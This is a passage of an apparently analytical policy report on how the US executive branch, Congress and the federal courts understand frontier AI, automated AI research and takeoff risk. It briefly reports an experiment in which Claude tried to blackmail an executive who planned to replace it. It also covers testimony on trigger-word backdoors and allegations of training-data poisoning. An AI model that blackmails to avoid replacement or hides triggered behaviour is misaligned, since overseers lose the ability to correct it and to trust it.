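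The presidential transition made matters worse. Buchanan says his whole group had left by January 2025. Many of the White House officials who had heard OpenAI's estimate had probably left, or were about to leave, by the time it could be checked against events.

### The Trump administration and cyber risk

The Trump administration came in opposed to much of what Biden's had done on AI. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, says in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) that Biden's team was building the scaffolding for a large system of regulation, and that Trump's team dismantled much of it. This was mainly a disagreement about regulation. Officials can agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether to regulate it, so a deregulatory policy is poor evidence that an administration doesn't understand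 AI.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI act as its operators intend. Whoever wrote this knew that the problem exists and judged it less urgent than speed. The sentence alone does not show how well they understood either risk.

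By May 2026 the administration's attitude appeared to be changing. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) describes it as close to adopting many of the policies it had criticised. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) saw signs of the same shift in reports of a planned executive order on sharing information about cyber risks, and in a series of meetings between senior White House staff and the heads of AI companies. Judging from outside the administration, they presume that officials had begun to take the cyber risks of frontier models seriously, but they call the administration's signals inconsistent and ambiguous.

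Later events support them. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can designate a model as a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities. This authority and OpenAI's notice to the White House in August about delaying Astra suggest that officials now have procedures and contacts for cyber risk.

Specialists also seem to have an accurate picture of what AI agents can do in cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity part of the IST survey, which 42 people answered, 92% said that today's AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% said agents could match human experts on specific cyber tasks. Astra's later test results support these views. Only 28% were at least somewhat confident that people could rein in an AI agent that went beyond its task on a computer network, and nobody was highly confident.

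Cybersecurity is probably the easiest frontier AI capability for the government to understand. The NSA and other agencies already employ people who find and exploit software flaws, and these people can recognize a working attack without a theory of AGI. Few agencies have staff with comparable experience of training a frontier model.

### Differences between agencies

The IST survey cannot show which agencies understand AI best, because it gives no results by agency. It also included few people who had worked at some of the most important agencies. Of the respondents with government experience, 47% had worked at the Pentagon but only 9%, or about nine people, had worked at the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based.

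Buchanan's account is more specific, though it is one man's opinion. He says some leaders in the intelligence agencies understood what was coming, and names David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines and Charles Luftig at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, all of whom served under Biden. At the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies more widely, he expected many people to reply that they had worked on AI for decades and had funded research in the 1980s. That experience may hinder an agency's understanding if it leads the agency to treat a frontier model as a familiar technology.

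Buchanan calls the government's understanding of emerging technology "nascent". He thinks it improved over his four years but may have worsened since, because some of the sharpest people have left the intelligence agencies. He points to the firing of Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief AI officer, whom he considers one of the best civil servants he worked with. If he is right about Nguyen, the NSA lost an unusually able AI specialist before its director became responsible for designating frontier models. But Buchanan has never worked in an intelligence agency, and he says he does not know the current situation there.

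The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, to budget cuts. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a 75-day shutdown of its parent department then sent the remaining staff home. CISA planned to hire more than 300 people, which would replace under a third of those it lost. Even if a White House adviser understands that AI can attack a water system, the system's operators still need someone at CISA to call.

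### What officials know about research automation

An official who understands a model's cyber risk knows only part of what the model can do. AlterNet quotes Buchanan urging people to see current models "not as cyber models, but as generally capable models" that can do expert work in biology and other fields too. An order that singles out models for their cyber capabilities could miss one that was ordinary at hacking but exceptional at AI research.

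None of the IST survey's 58 findings concerns how companies train models or how much of their research is now done by AI. The questions about AGI record when respondents expect it, but not whether they know what might produce it, so an answer of "2032" could come from careful study of the feedback loop or from reading a few headlines.

Buchanan is one of the few former officials to have discussed the loop publicly in any detail. In late 2025 he said that the best evidence for it so far was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a way to do matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI training, 23% better. This is a real example of AI improving the process that makes AI, but the figure alone is weak evidence about takeoff. If that operation took up a tenth of training time, for instance, making it 23% faster would shorten the whole run by only about 2%. An official briefed on the 23%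 figure would need to know to ask how much of the training time the operation takes up.

Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that companies do not always disclose what their internal models can do, so even an official who asked good questions might not get answers. The cyber work gives agencies a partial view, since a model that can find obscure flaws in complicated software can probably also do much of the programming that AI research requires. But a test of hacking skill cannot show how much faster a company's researchers work with the model, or how many of its chips are running it.

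## What does Congress understand, and where could it get expertise?

A few members of Congress clearly understand that AI could automate AI research or act against its operators' intentions. Most have said too little in public to show whether they do. IST had to ask national security practitioners for their views on AI, but members of Congress give theirs in hearings, interviews and speeches. These statements may not show what a member understands, because the member may be tailoring them to an audience and an aide may have written them.

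### What members say in public

In January 2026 one analyst tried to assess what every member of Congress thought about AI. The analyst used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's statements about AI, then used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score how seriously members took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. The China score ran from 0 for members who never connected AI with China to 100 for those who cited no other consideration. The analyst then compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

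About 20 members of Congress, under 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

Neither party took AGI clearly more seriously than the other. The analyst's list consists of ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Most of the members with the highest scores for worry about humanity were Democrats, but so few members scored that high that a handful of speeches could change the result. Members of both parties repeatedly brought up China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

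Some people on the list plainly know the subject. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. The evidence for others is much weaker. Dan Crenshaw is listed because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Eric Burlison is listed for saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who have never heard of AGI would agree with. The list omits Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in AI.

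His absence is less strange than it looks, because the scores measure belief rather than understanding. A member could understand reinforcement learning perfectly and score low because he doubted that AGI was near, or score high by reading out an alarming sentence written by an aide. Silence doesn't prove ignorance either, since some of the 151 may leave AI to colleagues on the relevant committees or discuss it only in closed briefings.

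Claude could also have missed some statements, and GPT-4o could have misread some that Claude found. The analyst checked many of the quotations and found very few errors. The analyst also spot-checked some of the scores, but still calls them noisy. Noise tends to blur differences between groups, so there could be a real party split that the scores don't show. The analysis predates Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some members' minds.

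### The hearing of June 2025

Hearings are better evidence of what members understand than speeches are, because members have to respond to witnesses. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* is the transcript of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on 25 June 2025. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank.

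Fourteen members asked questions. One asked about automated AI research, and three asked about AI systems acting against people's intentions. The others mostly asked about chips, energy, jobs, regulation and Chinese theft of technology, which is reasonable for a committee on China.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to asking about takeoff. He said that software engineers used to write each rule a program would follow, whereas an AI system in effect works out its own. He then said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked how the United States could use this while denying China the same ability. When he asked where the red line was, Beall put it at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, and Moran agreed.

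This was a good question from someone who described himself as still learning how AI works, though it did not clearly distinguish training a model from using a finished model to do research. More importantly, nobody asked how the government would know that a company had crossed Beall's line. Moran wanted a line that China must not cross, although American companies led the field and were likely to reach it first.

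Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their advanced AI systems, and whether that could harm everyone even if the United States kept control of its own. She also asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Several of her colleagues assumed that winning the race would keep the country safe, and her questions showed why it might not. But she had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and whether AI companies should help pay for infrastructure, so she had to request written answers.

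Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was worried by an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, though he wasn't sure at first which company's model it was. Clark told him not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a trigger word could set off hidden behaviour in a similar way, and that one of its teams would need about a month to check a single model for it.

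Dunn asked only about Chinese models, but his question pointed to a serious weakness in testing. Hidden behaviour would be just as hard to find in an American model.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, reasonably defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it was known to be safe, and that he was writing a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. The rule on release would come too late for a system its developer was already using internally, and the bill would need a test of alignment that does not yet exist.

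In other questions, members took advanced AI seriously but showed no grasp of how it might go wrong. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He then asked about energy and the memory bandwidth of chips sold to China, which few non-specialists would know to raise, but not about whether the winner could control what it had built. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether prioritising safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety with airbags, which help to sell cars, while Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety absolutely could slow the country down. Congress has to weigh safety against speed, but a member could ask Johnson's question without knowing anything about AI.

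Clark testified that it might be possible to build AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses needed mandatory outside checks. Clark thought it was too early to say, because industry and government first had to design the tests, ideally within a year. On that schedule, the tests would have been ready in mid-2026 and Congress would only then have started considering whether to require them, so any law would probably have come after the systems it was meant to cover. Khanna moved on to unemployment among graduates, and no member asked Clark what evidence supported his dates.

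### The roundtable of April 2026

Ten months later, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a House Oversight subcommittee met with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the lawmakers as anxious, and many of them brought up Mythos.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a panellist from a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know far more about how models work. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible limits in place.

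Members also asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography and energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the US military use lethal force. This is close to a question about control, since he had noticed that a model's training can override its user's wishes. Burlison, who is on the January list of members who take AGI seriously, compared an automated factory with *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

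None of the questions in the report is about how much the companies had automated their own research. Fear of AI seems to have spread faster in Congress than knowledge of what might make it dangerous.

### Where members get technical advice

Members rely first on their personal staff, who usually cover several subjects each, and on committee staff, who tend to specialise more. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. He thinks technical talent is scarce, especially on the right. Yet these aides may have to advise on proposals like the Great American AI Act, a draft framework for frontier models of nearly 270 pages that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026.

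Congress also has its own research bodies. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is mainly an auditor, but in 2019 it set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". It has to cover all of science and technology, so only some of its staff can help with questions about frontier models.

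The TechCongress fellowship places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's think tank trains mid-career conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to meet AI companies in San Francisco. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff. A short course can teach an aide what post-training is, but the aide would still need an expert to consult when a company later publishes a surprising result.

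Companies are eager to answer Congress's questions. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap left by a lack of independent expertise, and naturally carry messages that suit the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, though not all of that concerned AI. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many of the best chip experts and makes its money selling chips.

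Refusing these briefings would be foolish, since nobody outside a company knows as much about its models. Clark gave the clearest explanation of hidden triggers at the June hearing, and he also told Khanna that compulsory checks were premature. He may have been right on both points, but members had no independent adviser to tell them which of his answers to question.

### Asking the AI

Policymakers are increasingly consulting AI systems. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey from the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. In it, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and now level with experts and web searches. The survey covers much more than Congress, so the figure for members and their aides could be higher or lower.

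Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they used AI every day (69% to 57%). If Hammond is correct that technical talent is scarcest on the right, heavy use does not indicate expertise. Someone can use a chatbot all day without learning how it was trained.

Congress has made these tools easier to get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. Copilot refuses political requests, such as criticising a party. In 2024, the House Administration Committee held a private meeting with House officers and outside experts. About 150 chiefs of staff attended, and the meeting led to the first guidance on using AI on Capitol Hill.

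A congressional office can learn something by trying a model. Before the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi's staff asked Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek to write a post promoting anorexia. Claude refused and DeepSeek complied. This was an easy and fair check of one safeguard on two products, but the staff could not have learned from it what either company's unreleased models could do.

Another problem with asking a model how to regulate AI is that the company that trained it has an interest in the answer. A busy aide is unlikely to notice a slight slant or a missing argument. There is no evidence that companies have slanted their models' answers on regulation, but an aide would have no easy way to tell if they had.

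### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972 to explain complex technologies to lawmakers. Committee heads requested studies, which ranged from quick reactions to analyses costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve the reports. The committee that requested a report received the full version, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

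The OTA produced about 750 reports over 23 years, or roughly 33 a year. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year at the time, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money. That is slightly less than the four AI companies above spent on lobbying in 2025.

The OTA's design dealt with two problems that still exist: advisers with a commercial interest and partisan distrust of advice. Committees could get advice from people who worked for Congress and had nothing to sell. A board split evenly between the parties approved the reports, so neither party could easily dismiss them. Congress still closed the office when it decided to cut its own costs.

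### Revive it, or build on what exists?

In 2018, Kosar and Zach Graves, now a colleague of Hammond's, proposed rebuilding a version of the OTA. Graves now thinks an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year. He says it would also need a different design, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. An office that answered only to committee chairs would be of little use to the many members whose ideas about AI never reach a committee vote.

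Kosar answers the objection about cost by noting, correctly, that the legislative branch's entire budget is a tiny share of federal spending. The difficulty is political. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to defend hiring more, even those who know what expertise they lack.

Speed is a harder problem. When scores can rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a careful study of AI capabilities could be out of date by the day it is published. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office released a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. It was one of the first such studies anywhere, but six months would still be too slow for a briefing on the latest model.

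Much of what members need to know changes slowly enough for a long report to be useful, including how pre-training works, why tests can miss an ability, and whether a shortage of computing power would limit automated research. For anything newer, a member needs an expert who can answer the same day. The original Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did both, and a new one that only wrote long reports would probably disappoint its supporters.

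Congress could never match what the companies pay, so a revived office probably wouldn't attract the leading researchers. Kosar accepts this, and argues that staff who know much more than the average legislator would be enough to improve debate. That seems right for most purposes. An adviser didn't need to know how to train a frontier model to notice that Clark's timetable for tests left no time to pass a law. Judging whether a company has really sped up its own research as it claims would take much rarer skills, and even excellent staff would need the company's data.

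Enlarging GAO's science team would be quicker than creating a new office. The team has already doubled in size once and has been doing the OTA's old job since 2019, though Kosar does not regard it as a full replacement. Congress could also pay for more technical staff on the committees that handle AI. These staff would be present while members negotiated a bill, but they would be more exposed to politics than GAO's analysts, because the party that controls a chamber also controls most of its committees' staff.

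Fellows are the quickest option, and they cost Congress little because outside organisations often pay them. Critics say too many fellowships have links to the tech industry. These links can matter even when fellows are honest, because funders may choose people who already share their views. Kosar still thinks the fellowships do good overall, particularly if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but he asks why the legislative branch borrows expertise from the private sector when it could hire people itself.

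Congress should probably start by expanding GAO's team and the committee staff, offering permanent jobs to the best fellows, and using public money to pay for more of the fellowships. A new OTA would be worth $100 million if it gave Congress both quick answers and long studies. But Congress could spend two years arguing about its design, so it shouldn't delay the cheaper steps while it decides.

### The new Congress

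The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They will have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 2 December, with three races undecided. The Republicans will have at least 173.

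Democrats gained 45 House seats, so dozens of new members will need to learn the subject from the beginning. At least two of the members who questioned Clark in June 2025 are leaving. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) lists Zach Nunn as losing his House seat and Ashley Hinson as losing her Senate race. Democrats will also control the committees and decide which hearings to hold and whom to summon. If the analysis of members' statements is even roughly right, the change of party will not by itself make Congress take AGI more seriously, because members of both parties took it about equally seriously.

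Other issues will compete with AI for Congress's attention. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes the Democrats' 100-day agenda on the cost of living, with early votes on health care. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* adds that they plan many investigations, including one into how President Trump's family has become wealthier. Neither report mentions AI among these plans.

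Expertise could still have its quickest effect in investigations. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, suggests that Congress question company staff under oath. He would ask which models the companies are training and how much computing power they are using, what evidence Anthropic has that further self-improvement is safe, and whether any company has left embarrassing safety results unpublished. Truthful answers would supply some of the information about takeoff that outsiders lack, and Congress wouldn't have to pass a new reporting law first. But an executive can answer accurately while telling a member very little, and it takes someone who knows the subject to notice and ask again.

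Regulating the companies would be much harder. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong AI bill could get enough support at today's level of concern, but he points out that presidents find it hard to veto the bills that keep the government running. Congress funds GAO and its other support bodies through annual spending bills of this kind, so it could probably hire its own experts even if the president opposed binding rules for AI companies. Kosar writes in Transformer that Congress already has the authority to make these bodies as large as it likes but does not seem to want to.

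## What do the federal courts understand?

Federal judges have written good accounts of the data that goes into a language model, but very little about how fast AI could improve. This is mostly because a judge has to answer the question that the parties bring, usually from the evidence they supply, whereas a member of Congress can ask a witness about almost anything. The IST survey covered national security practitioners, not judges, so the best evidence of what judges understand is their written opinions.

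### How a court learns about technology

Before a trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Each side can also hire expert witnesses, and the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough for the court to hear their testimony. For example, *Motions in Limine and Daubert Motion* (2026), a pretrial order in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, addressed a request to exclude four opinions from one expert. People outside a case can offer their views in friend-of-the-court briefs.

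Discovery can reveal things that a company would never publish. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, draws on internal messages, staff testimony and expert reports to describe how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books and tested how different selections of books affected its models. By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra covers its training data in one sentence. In the lawsuit, Anthropic also handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into various models, but later took it back. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, which an agency that relies on voluntary disclosure can't do.

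He would not have learned about takeoff from any of this. Copying without permission is legal if it is "fair use", which depends mainly on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. Neither side in such a case gains much by explaining how far a company has automated its research.

Two days later the same court ruled in Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) does include an internal company forecast, in which Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Chhabria mentioned it because courts must consider whether copying is commercial.

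### What the two rulings say about training

Alsup identified four kinds of copy. Engineers made the first by copying a book from Anthropic's library into a training set, the second by removing material such as page numbers, and the third by converting the text into numbers that stand for short sequences of characters. During training, the model learned statistical relationships among trillions of these sequences. The fourth copy was whatever the finished model retained.

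This is a good account of how a book becomes training data, except perhaps for the claim that Anthropic reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study". Search software often does this, but a model needs the word endings to write fluent English, so somebody may have misunderstood the process. This detail made no difference to the ruling.

Alsup also wrote that other steps in training, and further steps refining the model, were "not at issue". He was probably right for copyright purposes, but the later steps presumably include reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

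Chhabria explained the basic training step more clearly, but he described the model as guessing a word that the developer had removed from a text. Strictly speaking, models like Llama predict what comes next, as he wrote elsewhere in the ruling. He also treated tokens as whole words and punctuation marks, but many are fragments of words, as Alsup recognised.

He did mention post-training, which he said developers use to improve a model at specific tasks or to prevent offensive statements. But he wrote that a model's training data limits its outputs. His example was an image model trained only on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, which would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge when asked for a bridge. This describes pre-training fairly well but is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where an automatic check can reward a solution that nobody had written down. An official who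 relied on the bridge example might conclude that AI could never do original research. Meta and the authors did not dispute this background, so neither had a reason to correct it.

The rulings seem to contradict each other on how much a model memorises. Alsup wrote that Anthropic's models had memorised their training books almost word for word and could have recited them. Chhabria found that Llama could not reproduce any meaningful part of the authors' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training text and never got more than 50 tokens (probably under 40 words). The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests of the Llama model most prone to repetition.

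Both judges could be right, because the models were different and Meta had post-trained its own to avoid repeating such text. But Alsup's passage about Claude states an assumption rather than a finding. Anthropic had asked him to rule without a trial, so he had to take disputed facts in the authors' favour, and he wrote that he was taking this one for granted.

### Did the outcomes depend on it?

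Anthropic won on training despite that assumption, partly because the authors who sued did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. It lost on the pirated books it had kept in its library. That was the most expensive part of the case, and a judge could have decided it without knowing what a neural network is. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* reports that the company settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covered only its past liability for pirated works.

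The judges' analogies mattered more than their accounts of the mechanics. Alsup compared competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who are taught to write well, and concluded that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He recognized that AI can do human work on a scale people can't match, which is also why automated research could matter so much.

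Yet Meta won, because the authors had presented no evidence that AI-written books would dilute the market for theirs. Chhabria's own understanding of AI favoured the authors, but he wrote that "courts can't decide cases based on general understandings." A judge who knew a great deal about takeoff would have the same problem if neither side raised it.

The friend-of-the-court briefs didn't fill the gap. The six in Kadrey came from law professors, a civil liberties organisation, and groups representing creators and publishers.

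### AGI on trial

AGI came up in Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk accused the company of violating its original non-profit structure by becoming a business. His lawyers called Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI tried to block his testimony, arguing that his opinions were personal views without scientific authority, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably allow it.

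According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), she then told the lawyers that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe". He could still discuss discrimination, lost jobs and the race between companies. ABC News quotes him as saying that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage".

Her decision is weak evidence of what she thinks about extinction. A judge can exclude testimony that would distract or prejudice a jury, even if the expert is right, and Musk's claims were about what OpenAI had done with a charity.

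In one of the most prominent AI trials yet, the jury heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the substance of his claims. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

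### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin had to deal with frontier AI more directly. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

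In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, Lin blocked these measures as probably illegal, in part because they appeared to punish Anthropic for criticising the government. A LessWrong user reposted the ruling in full as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The accompanying injunction, Lin (2026), left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it was not the court's role to decide who should judge which military uses of AI are safe.

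Lin's account of the technology is accurate. She explained that Claude can use tools and work as an agent, that a model's responses can diverge from its trainers' goals, and that this risk grows when the model works with little supervision. Almost all of this came from a sworn statement by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The Pentagon's technical case was weak. An under secretary had written that Anthropic could poison Claude's training data, that the model might contain hidden backdoors, and that it could degrade as the company added data. Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon didn't dispute this. Its lawyer admitted he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent, though he said an audit was under way.

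But Anthropic's reply concerned changes after delivery. It did not rule out hidden behaviour learned in training, which Dunn and Clark discussed at the June 2025 hearing. A well-prepared government expert could have pressed this point. Lin did not need to settle it, because the Pentagon had given no good reason to think that a company openly insisting on limits was likely to become a saboteur. A more serious case could still fail if the government cannot explain a technical risk to a judge.

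She ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued. A court can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but neither side has long to gather evidence.

### Who decides what an AI law means?

Judges' technical knowledge has mattered more to regulation since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, but they now have to decide for themselves what the law means.

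Suppose Congress required companies to report any model whose "training" used more than a certain amount of computing power. A company might stay below the limit in pre-training, use much more for reinforcement learning, and argue that the second stage was refinement and did not count. Under Chevron, a court would probably have accepted the agency's reading if the law was unclear and the reading was reasonable. Now a judge would decide what "training" covers. Bartz and Kadrey would be little help, since Alsup set refinement aside and Chhabria described post-training only briefly. The ruling could determine whether the law covered a growing share of AI progress.

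Even the Supreme Court can get a technical term wrong. The day before it decided Loper Bright, it released an opinion on air pollution that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides. The Court corrected the mistake, which did not affect the result. But a similar confusion could decide a case about the definition of "training".

Loper Bright leaves some deference in place. Courts still give considerable weight to an agency's factual findings, so a judge would probably be reluctant to second-guess a CAISSI test result. Congress can also explicitly authorise an agency to define a term. An AI law should do this for terms such as "training" and "frontier model", and let the agency update the definitions within stated limits. At oral argument in the case, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as her example of a subject on which Congress can barely see a week ahead.

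### How judges are learning

The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, published *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* in 2023. At the end of 2025 it released a new edition of its *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with a chapter on AI. These guides can teach a judge enough to follow most expert testimony, but the manual's previous edition came out in 2011, and revisions that far apart cannot keep up with frontier AI. Judicial education is also vulnerable to political pressure. In early 2026 the Center withdrew the manual's new climate science chapter after Republican state attorneys general objected.

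The judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 covers the courts' own use of AI and doesn't explain how companies build frontier models. It permits judges and staff to use AI, but warns them to check its output and not to delegate decisions to it. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. For example, if Anthropic called no expert and offered its models' ratings of how much research Claude leads, the judge might have to assess whether the method was sound. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the remaining steps mean the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

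### Experts who work for the court

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert who works for neither side. Both sides receive the expert's findings and can question the expert under oath, and in most civil cases they share the cost. A judge can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject but doesn't give evidence. Judges rarely do either, though Alsup appointed an independent economist to assess damages in an earlier case between Oracle and Google.

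An independent expert would be most useful where both sides have left something out. In the Pentagon case, the expert could have asked about behaviour learned before delivery. With a court order protecting confidentiality, an expert could also examine company records that most agencies never see.

Finding someone neutral would be difficult. Many of the people who know most about frontier training work for the companies or own shares in them, and one side or the other would object to an academic with public views as strong as Russell's. Technical advisers carry an extra risk, because the parties can't cross-examine them and may never learn of a mistake. When the result depends on a disputed technical fact, judges should prefer an expert whom both sides can question. They should also ask advisers to put their explanations in writing for both sides.

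Even an excellent expert would have to stick to the issues in the case. If an expert in a copyright lawsuit found evidence in a company's files that AI was doing most of the company's research, the judge might have no reason to hear about it. The confidentiality order could also prevent the expert from telling anyone else in government.

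## Why are companies' plans for superintelligence often dismissed?

Leading AI companies have publicly said that they want to build superintelligence, but many people in and around government either don't believe them or don't think it matters. Some of their reasons are good, but most are reasons to doubt that the companies will succeed soon, and are much weaker as reasons to doubt that the companies are trying.

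### Goals, forecasts and warnings

People often accept or reject a company's goals, forecasts and warnings together, as if they were one claim. Its goals are what it wants to build, its forecasts are when it expects to succeed, and its warnings are what it thinks could go wrong.

OpenAI has stated its goal unusually plainly. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a nearer target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it already has an "automated research intern", which can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. An automated researcher could start the feedback loop that leads to superintelligence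 without being superintelligent itself.

The companies' leaders also make forecasts. In early 2025, Altman and Elon Musk expected that within four years AI would do most laptop work at least as well as people do, according to Time's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*. Musk thought AI smarter than all humans combined would arrive around 2029 or 2030. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

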